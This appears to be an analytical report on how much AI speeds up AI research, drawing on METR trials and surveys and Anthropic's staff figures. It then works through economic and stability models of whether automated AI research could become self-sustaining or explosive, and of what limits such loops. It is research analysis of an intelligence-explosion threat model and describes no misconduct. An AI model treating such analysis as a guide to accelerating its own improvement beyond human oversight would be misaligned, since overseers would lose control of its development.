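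The increase in value lies between the speedup on the work people did before AI and the speedup on the work they do with it. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, halving the time a code change takes raises value by 41%. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI saves more time. When AI reduces a code change from five hours to one, the old work gets 67% faster, value rises by 124%, and the new work gets 200% faster. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out this ordering for anyone who divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it. The ordering may not hold for people who misjudge how much AI helps them.

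METR's researchers call a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Such a job may take an agent ten minutes and nominally save forty hours, yet add little to the research.

### METR's trials and survey

The most direct way to measure the time AI saves is to randomly allow it on some tasks and forbid it on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster (Complex Systems, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*). The study used tools that are now nearly two years old, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and METR's measurements is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

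METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

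METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some declined to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

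Amy Deng at METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and Deng divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people, and the person with the highest ratio typically had more than two agents running at once. Deng treats the ratios as loose upper limits on the productivity gain from AI, partly because they leave out work done without AI and partly because they include work that staff would not have done without it. In a sample of eight code changes, staff said they would not have made three and a half of them without AI.

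Epoch AI used Deng's approach on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those contributors must be getting a great deal of help from AI, but the estimate measures only the labour needed to reproduce a change, not how useful the change was.

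The best evidence so far on how much AI adds to the value of people's work is a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median was 3 times when METR asked about speed, as one would expect if people were filling their time with tasks that AI does quickly. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

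Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

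Almost all of this evidence measures the gain before subtracting the cost of computing, one of the main expenses. As a rough check, the median survey respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests a gain well above the price of a subscription. METR regards this answer as weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value their workers produce.

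### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

Anthropic's June 2026 report contains three widely quoted numbers, which measure different things. One is Claude's share of the merged code, which had passed 80% by May. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes code generated by other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said the share is 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. But the share measures only who wrote the code. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that has very little value.

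Another measure is the amount of code engineers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines regardless of quality. The company does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code. Claude's code was worse than that of Anthropic's staff in late 2025, but many of them think it had become roughly as good by the time of the report.

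The third number is the fourfold gain from the March 2026 staff poll, which compared work with Claude Mythos Preview to work with no AI model. The poll covered projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded many Cadillac tasks. Anthropic doubts the figure, partly because of METR's research on overestimates. METR had been harsher about an earlier Anthropic survey, which it reviewed as part of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about risk.

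### Inferring productivity from the volume of code

If self-reports are unreliable, the volume of code might offer a way around them. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to work out what eight times as much code implies about productivity. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on two inputs:

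*Y* = *q*<sub>c</sub><sup>β</sup> × *q*<sub>o</sub><sup>1−β</sup>.

If researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, and AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* but does nothing for the rest of their work, their productivity rises by a factor of *U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>. For example, if they spent half of their time coding and AI multiplies the amount of code by 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

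This formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a fixed degree, but the real degree might be lower or higher. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is low for left and right shoes, because more of one is useless without the other, and high for butter and margarine, because either will do. Kwa recalculates productivity for a range of *σ* values, assuming that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way.

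| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely moves. When *σ* is low, researchers shift their time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have become enormously faster to yield eight times the code, and this frees many hours for other work. When *σ* is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel because of a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the change in productivity is approximately

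Δ ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1).

The expression in square brackets equals zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which is very close to eight.

Despite the coincidence, the estimate still depends on *β*. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the estimate falls to 1.9. If they spent 70%, it rises to 4.3. Productivity more than doubles only if coding took up over a third of their time. Kwa chose one half for *β* because it was roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable. He is very unsure of it and agrees that a fuller analysis should vary it.

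The model also treats every line of code as equally useful. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, in the middle of that range, lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times its old level.

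Some of the new code may not matter much. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to build a web page for following long agent runs, or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check. Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems are large enough to undermine the argument. If AI code is one and a half times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers produce roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the same formula gives a productivity gain of only 1.6. However, the original estimate of 2.8 leaves out any benefit from AI in work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise to 3.2.

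Kwa's best guess for the gain is about 2.5, but with the public data anything from about 1.5 to 3 is plausible. The note therefore shows that a substantial gain is likely, but not that it exceeds two. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they would miss if it were gone.

Capability progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researcher productivity, so even an exact productivity figure would not give its rate. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research grows with researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make research only 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. This may explain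 why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall pace, even though its staff felt several times as productive.

By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain, while benchmark scores for its models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR examined the company's data and considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

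### Why one gain does not guarantee the next

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a new coding agent doubles the pace to 20. If later models are better products but no better at research, the pace will stay at 20 points a year instead of doubling again to 40. The agent is worth many times what it cost, but progress has sped up only once. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to keep raising the pace without more staff or chips.

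Under Amdahl's law, a second gain can be smaller than the first even if AI improves by just as much. In the earlier example, a tenfold speedup on 80% of the work cut a 100-hour project to 28 hours. Another tenfold speedup on the same part would cut it only to 20.8 hours, making the project about 35% faster. Nearly all of those 20.8 hours would go to work that AI does not speed up. For another large gain, AI would have to take over some of that work, and its success at coding is limited evidence that it can.

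An improvement may also fail to reach the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) points out that only part of the potential gain survives the development process, because people or machines must evaluate each result and build it into a successor. The remaining research may also have become harder. Progress can therefore be fast without being self-sustaining, for example because a company has bought more chips. It can also become self-sustaining while the effect is still too small to notice. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Testing this estimate requires data from several generations of models on how much each one speeds up work on the next and how much harder that work has become.

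## When improvement sustains itself

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The claim that AI could drive its own progress at an ever faster pace goes back to a few sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything again. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

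The forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on the date. Its first steps are sound. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But the explosion does not follow, because it requires more than one better machine, and the premises do not determine how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build.

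In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument as a series of steps. Each machine creates a successor that exceeds it by at least a fixed margin, and enough of these steps lead to an intelligence far beyond the human level. The argument depends on his "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. It would fail if intelligence had a ceiling, if more intelligent systems were not better designers, or if returns diminished. For example, if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

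In terms of effort, the same premise is that each improvement has to make the next one at least as easy. Suppose a new model is a 20% better researcher than its predecessor, but the next improvement of the same size is 50% harder to find. If the last improvement took a year, the next takes 1.5/1.2 years, or fifteen months, and the one after that takes nearly nineteen. Every machine in this series designs a better one, just as Good said it would, but progress still slows down. If instead the model is 50% better and the next improvement is only 20% harder to find, each step takes 80% as long as the one before.

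*Against the singularity hypothesis* objects that the argument relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not justify them. The objection may be right, but Good's logic cannot settle it. The dispute is about how quickly research ability grows compared with the difficulty of research, and economists have tried to measure both.

### Three meanings of "self-sustaining"

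People use "self-sustaining" to describe different kinds of improvement. Some mean full automation, where improvement runs without people. Others mean that improvement keeps up its pace without growing inputs, as when a company stops adding staff and chips but its algorithms still improve by the same percentage every year. Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for improvement that speeds up without growing inputs.

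Most technologies cannot keep improving at the same pace on constant inputs. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required an ever larger research effort. Whether AI can do better is untested, because AI companies' inputs have never stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading laboratories grow two to three times a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3 times a year. The steady rise of AI capability so far therefore doesn't show what would happen if inputs stopped growing.

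### The Jones model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* the amount by which it rises per year, and *R* the research effort that goes into raising it. In its simplest form, the model is

*Ȧ* = *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>.

Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in *Ȧ* when the quantity raised to that exponent increases by 1%. The exponent *λ* is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *φ* combines two opposite effects of past discoveries. They give researchers better tools, which raises *φ*, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

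If research effort is held constant, *Ȧ* = *A*<sup>φ</sup> in suitable units. The growth rate is the yearly rise divided by the current level, *Ȧ*/*A*, which equals *A*<sup>φ−1</sup>. It falls as *A* grows if *φ* is below one and rises if *φ* is above one. The table shows three cases that all start with a growth rate of 100% a year.

| *φ* | Growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled | Time for the first quadrupling | Time for the next quadrupling |
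|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half the original rate | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | Twice the original rate | 1 year | 6 months |

At *φ* = 0.5, efficiency never stops rising, but each quadrupling takes twice as long as the last. At *φ* = 1, growth is exponential. At *φ* = 1.5, the growth rate itself rises, even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Economists call *φ* = 1 a knife-edge because the slightest change in *φ* shifts growth into one of the other two patterns.

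Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI put *φ* below one. If people did all the research and their number stayed constant, progress would therefore slow. Any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from another source.

### Adding the loop through AI

The other source is the AI itself. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training computation, which then does more of the research. Research effort *R* then includes AI agents as well as people and the computing power they use for experiments, so it grows whenever the models improve.

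Two more elasticities describe this loop. Capability rises by *c* percent when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and research effort rises by *e* percent when capability rises by 1%. The elasticities multiply because the output of each step is the input of the next, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by *e* × *c* percent. Each 1% rise in effort raises the yearly improvement by *λ* percent, so the strength of the full loop is *λ* × *e* × *c*.

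Meanwhile the same 1% gain also acts directly, through the better tools and the used-up ideas, and changes the yearly improvement by *φ* percent. The two effects happen side by side, so they add. Growth accelerates on constant outside inputs if

*φ* + *λ* × *e* × *c* > 1.

For example, with *φ* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.7 and *c* = 2, the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI is 0.7. Neither is enough alone, but together they add up to 1.1.

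Nobody can observe *φ* and *λ* separately with any confidence. Provided *φ* is below one, however, moving it to the other side and dividing gives a more useful version:

[*λ*/(1 − *φ*)] × *e* × *c* > 1.

The term in square brackets is called the return to research, *r*, and we can infer it from past growth rates. Efficiency has improved at a fairly steady rate while research effort has grown quickly, so the extra effort must have roughly offset the increasing difficulty. In the Jones model, this balance holds when *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* likewise states that if algorithms have improved faster than the inputs to research have grown, extra research more than offsets the rising difficulty.

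### What the numbers say

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and assume that research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. To estimate *c*, they treat capability as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index and look at how the index rises with training computation, which gives about 6.5. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Given how they define capability, one more point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

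With a return to research of 1, improvement can just sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive. That productivity gain eventually makes the algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. Each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 index points, so the more efficient algorithms raise the score by another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

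The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI raised productivity. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

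All of these numbers are uncertain. The return to research depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The next table changes only that rate.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, the estimate used) | 1.0 | 15% |
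| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. These would put the threshold between 13% and 8% per point, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough on the highest estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

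The figure of 6.5 is better grounded, but it comes from a regression that measures how capability responds to more computation, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Other research they cite finds that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. If new algorithms have their full effect only in bigger training runs, the figure would be lower than 6.5 for a company that stopped adding chips. The choice of scale for the index doesn't matter, because stretching it would change both the 6.5 and the 15% but leave their product the same.

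Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for *e*. The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because Anthropic doubts the fourfold gain. It also measures only the productivity of people, who are one input to research among several. One estimate puts labour at about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share of research effort is similar, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6 times, or 3% per index point. That is about a fifth of what the condition requires, which is close to the optimistic end of Naam's estimate that the feedback must become five to ten times stronger.

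The average can also understate the recent effect, because AI did little for research at the start of those 16 points and a great deal at the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, enough to meet the condition on the calibration's own terms. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

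We can also estimate *e* from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers of the same ability. How much this raises research effort depends on how much of the research AI workers do. A company that divides its budget sensibly will spend more on the inputs its research depends on most, so the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates roughly how important they are. At a share of one fifth, an extra index point would raise research effort by 3% to 6%. For an extra point to raise it by 15%, AI workers would have to take up at least half of the research budget. The laboratories know this share but have not published it so far.

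Two of the paper's nine economists work at METR, and they describe the calibration in a METR note as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On the available figures, the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself over the period the calibration covers, but the margin is small enough that a better estimate of any one term could reverse the result.

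The calibration also leaves out the revenue that AI earns. More capable AI earns more, and companies can spend those earnings on chips that make the next model better. Chips bought this way are part of the loop rather than an outside input. Because the effects of separate loops add up, the other loops can be weaker and progress can still sustain itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with both kinds of feedback. In its model, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the algorithmic loop because the economic loops are slower.

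### Feedback against growing difficulty

Burtsev reaches nearly the same condition by a different route, the mathematics of stability. Imagine a small, accidental improvement in a laboratory's AI. The question is whether its effect fades over later rounds of development or builds up. The answer depends on the number

*ℛ* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is the potential boost that a better AI gives to research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If an improvement could make research 10% more productive, half of that boost survives, and the remaining improvements have become 4% harder, *ℛ* is 1.25. *ℛ* works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above one, the effect of the improvement grows from round to round, and if it is below one, the effect dies out.

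In the economists' terms, *χa* is the strength of the loop through AI and *σ* is 1 − *φ*, so the two thresholds are the same. Burtsev's model adds a delay of *τ* years before an improvement leads to a better research tool. This delay does not change whether *ℛ* exceeds one, but it limits the growth rate of the improvement's effect to at most ln(*ℛ*)/*τ*. With a delay of six months, the effect needs at least seven years to double if *ℛ* is 1.05, but could double in about ten months if *ℛ* is 1.5.

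A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold without noticing for years. Feedback can also speed up progress without passing the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *ℛ* stays below one, yet AI reaches a specified level of general ability 2.7 years sooner than it would without feedback, and a much higher level 22 years sooner. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts.

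Burtsev also considers several organisations that learn from one another. Suppose that in each round, two laboratories reproduce 70% of the effect of their own improvements and pick up 40% of the effect of each other's. On its own, each has an *ℛ* of 0.7, and its gains fade. Together they reach 1.1, and the gains build up as they pass back and forth. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network in which no member passes the threshold moves from the lower level of ability to the higher one in 2.8 years. A group of secretive laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though its leader starts exactly at the threshold and its members put in more research effort. A calibration based on one company's staff survey, like the one above, could miss this kind of loop.

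### A test for each generation

Growth rates are an indirect measure of whether improvement is getting easier. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes comparing each system with the one that helped build it. There is "positive recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that needs less work than the older system to make a further improvement of comparable size, or that makes a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if this happens generation after generation.

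Whether improvement sustains itself depends on how quickly each model can find further improvements. Suppose a model needs 1,000 hours of computing to find a change that cuts training costs by 10%. If its successor needs only 300 hours to find the same change, the successor is a better researcher, but this is little evidence that progress will continue, because the change has already been made. The relevant measure is how long the successor takes to find another 10% cut, starting from the cheaper training method. If it takes 800 hours, the gain is positive. If it takes 1,200, the remaining improvements have become harder faster than the AI has become better.

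Progress can speed up even in the second case. A company with twice as many chips would get through the 1,200 hours sooner than it got through the first 1,000. Sunehag gives this as a general reason why progress can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, and adds that AI may shift the work from people to machines. Each improvement then takes more computation but less human effort, so results arrive faster if people were the scarce input. This would be a valuable net gain, but it would last only as long as the supply of computing kept growing.

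Sunehag's criterion is stricter than Burtsev's in requiring that the older system contributed to the gain. If human researchers redesigned the model without the older system's help and the new version was a better researcher, that would not count as a recursive gain. The criterion is also easier to test than the elasticities, at least in principle. A laboratory could give two generations of its model the same budget and ask each to improve the newer one, much as in the swap test for improvement procedures. Choosing improvements of "comparable" size would still take judgement, because whether two improvements are comparable depends on the scale used.

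### Growth to infinity

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI capability goes to infinity in finite time, which is much stronger than acceleration. In the Jones model this happens whenever the exponent *φ* exceeds one. With *φ* = 1.5, successive quadruplings of efficiency take a year, six months, three months and so on, so efficiency becomes infinite after two years. No one expects this to happen literally. The question is whether growth could follow such a curve for long enough to matter.

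Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit between now and any later date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite too, however large the gains have become.

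Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive trips take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the generation time shrinks too slowly and the total grows without limit. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. In the earlier version of Good's argument, each step took 80% as long as the one before, so the series would fit into five years.

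If the trips shorten fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time, so capability becomes infinite even if each trip adds only one unit. Without that shortening, no gain per trip is large enough to do this. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose trips do shorten. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they run twice as fast themselves and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, reaching infinite speed after four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Nothing in Good's argument makes the steps shorter.

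Generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum, and each new system were twice as capable as the last, capability would rise 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still plain exponential growth. Ord finds it plausible that growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates while automation shortens generation times, settles into a much faster exponential when they can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

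The result still allows growth to accelerate for a long time. If the gains keep increasing from trip to trip, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. A constant speed-up could also be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, we would see a decade of progress every year.

Ord also warns that the condition *φ* + *λec* > 1 describes the present, while growth to infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop. An elasticity above one is evidence for an explosion, but no measurement over a limited range can confirm one or rule it out. Some measures could even reach infinity without much happening. METR's time horizon, for example, would become infinite if a model stopped failing at the kinds of tasks in the test.

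### Why full automation does not settle the matter

In the models, improvement can still fail to sustain itself after a machine can replace human designers, although Good's argument makes that machine's arrival look decisive. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed number of chips. When its algorithms become 1% more efficient, the laboratory can run about 1% more AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows at the same rate as efficiency, so *e* × *c* equals one, and the condition simplifies to *r* > 1.

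If *r* is 0.7, progress in the fully automated laboratory might jump sharply at first, but it would then slow down. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. After that one-time jump, each gain in efficiency would add too few researchers to keep up with the growing difficulty of the research. At *r* = 1, the value in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the laboratory would be at the threshold between slowing down and speeding up, and would keep improving at a constant rate. With *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, if *r* stayed that high and no other limit intervened. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

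This calculation may understate the effect of full automation, because it counts only additional AI researchers and not smarter ones. Ord calls the modelled process a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound. The calculation may also overstate the effect, because research needs experiments, which compete with the AI researchers for chips. Good concluded that the explosion must follow, but neither correction makes it inevitable.

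Full automation is not necessary for acceleration either. If people in a laboratory choose every experiment and approve every result, but each additional index point makes the whole operation 18% more productive, the strength of the loop with the calibration's other values is 1 × 0.18 × 6.5, or about 1.2, and progress accelerates. Burtsev's *χ* leads to the same conclusion because it measures how much of the AI's contribution reaches the next system, not how much people are involved. Staff can keep *χ* high by quickly picking out the good ideas and building them in, whereas an autonomous system has a low *χ* if most of its results fail their tests.

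Such a laboratory cannot count on the 18% lasting. By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits how much each better model can add.

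## What can stop an improvement loop

A loop that meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration one year can fail to meet it the next, because each round of progress changes what limits the following one. The easy ideas can run out, experiments can require more chips than are available, some steps can still have to wait for people, or AI can keep improving a component that no longer matters much.

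### Ideas that get harder to find

Some improvements can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from a team's training data or correcting the balance between a model's size and its amount of training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives both as examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up.

The best-known attempt to measure this effect is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They compared growth in productivity with growth in research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) summarise the data for the United States in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity rose by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15% a year, so by the end research effort was nearly thirty times its starting level, while productivity was only two and a half times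 its starting level. Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a return to research, *r*, of about 0.27. A fully automated laboratory would need an *r* above one to keep speeding up.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support such a firm conclusion. Both series rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. A statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. There are other reasons to believe that research matters, but the exact return on it is much less certain than the length of the series suggests.

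Their estimates for software are higher.

| Field | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming (finding the best mix under fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

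Chess has by far the best data, with about 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Each of the other estimates relies on a single figure for the speed of progress and a count of people who published papers in the field. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the speed of progress used for it comes from a one-sentence claim in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

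Chess also shows a weakness in the usual shortcut of dividing growth rates. For Stockfish, the shortcut gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut is reliable only if effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Eth and Davidson used the shortcut in 2025 for their range of 1 to 4, and Cunningham and colleagues used it in their calibration.

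Tadepalli also uses it and gets 1.07 for AI, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Chips have grown faster than staff, so counting chips would bring the estimate below one if they made up more than about a fifth of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. A company that stopped adding staff and chips would provide much better evidence. If its algorithms still improved by at least the same percentage every year, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not be stopping the loop. A shrinking percentage would suggest that it was.

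### Computing power for experiments

Even with as many AI researchers as it wanted, a laboratory would need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and computing are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thought can reduce the computing needed, for example through better-chosen experiments or smaller tests, and complements if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

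The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily researchers can replace computing. Suppose that the two count equally, and that a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. With *σ* = 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold, and it could grow without limit if the laboratory kept adding researchers. With *σ* = 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, and no number of extra researchers would make it double.

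*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the consequences for a loop in which AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. As before, *λ* is the effect of research effort on progress and *φ* is the effect of past discoveries. *γ* is the weight of computing in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
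|---|---|
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 |

In the last case, chips limit research effort, so the loop can sustain itself only if past discoveries alone make new ones easy enough to find. Studies estimate that *φ*, which measures how much past discoveries help produce new ones, is below one, so the loop would fade.

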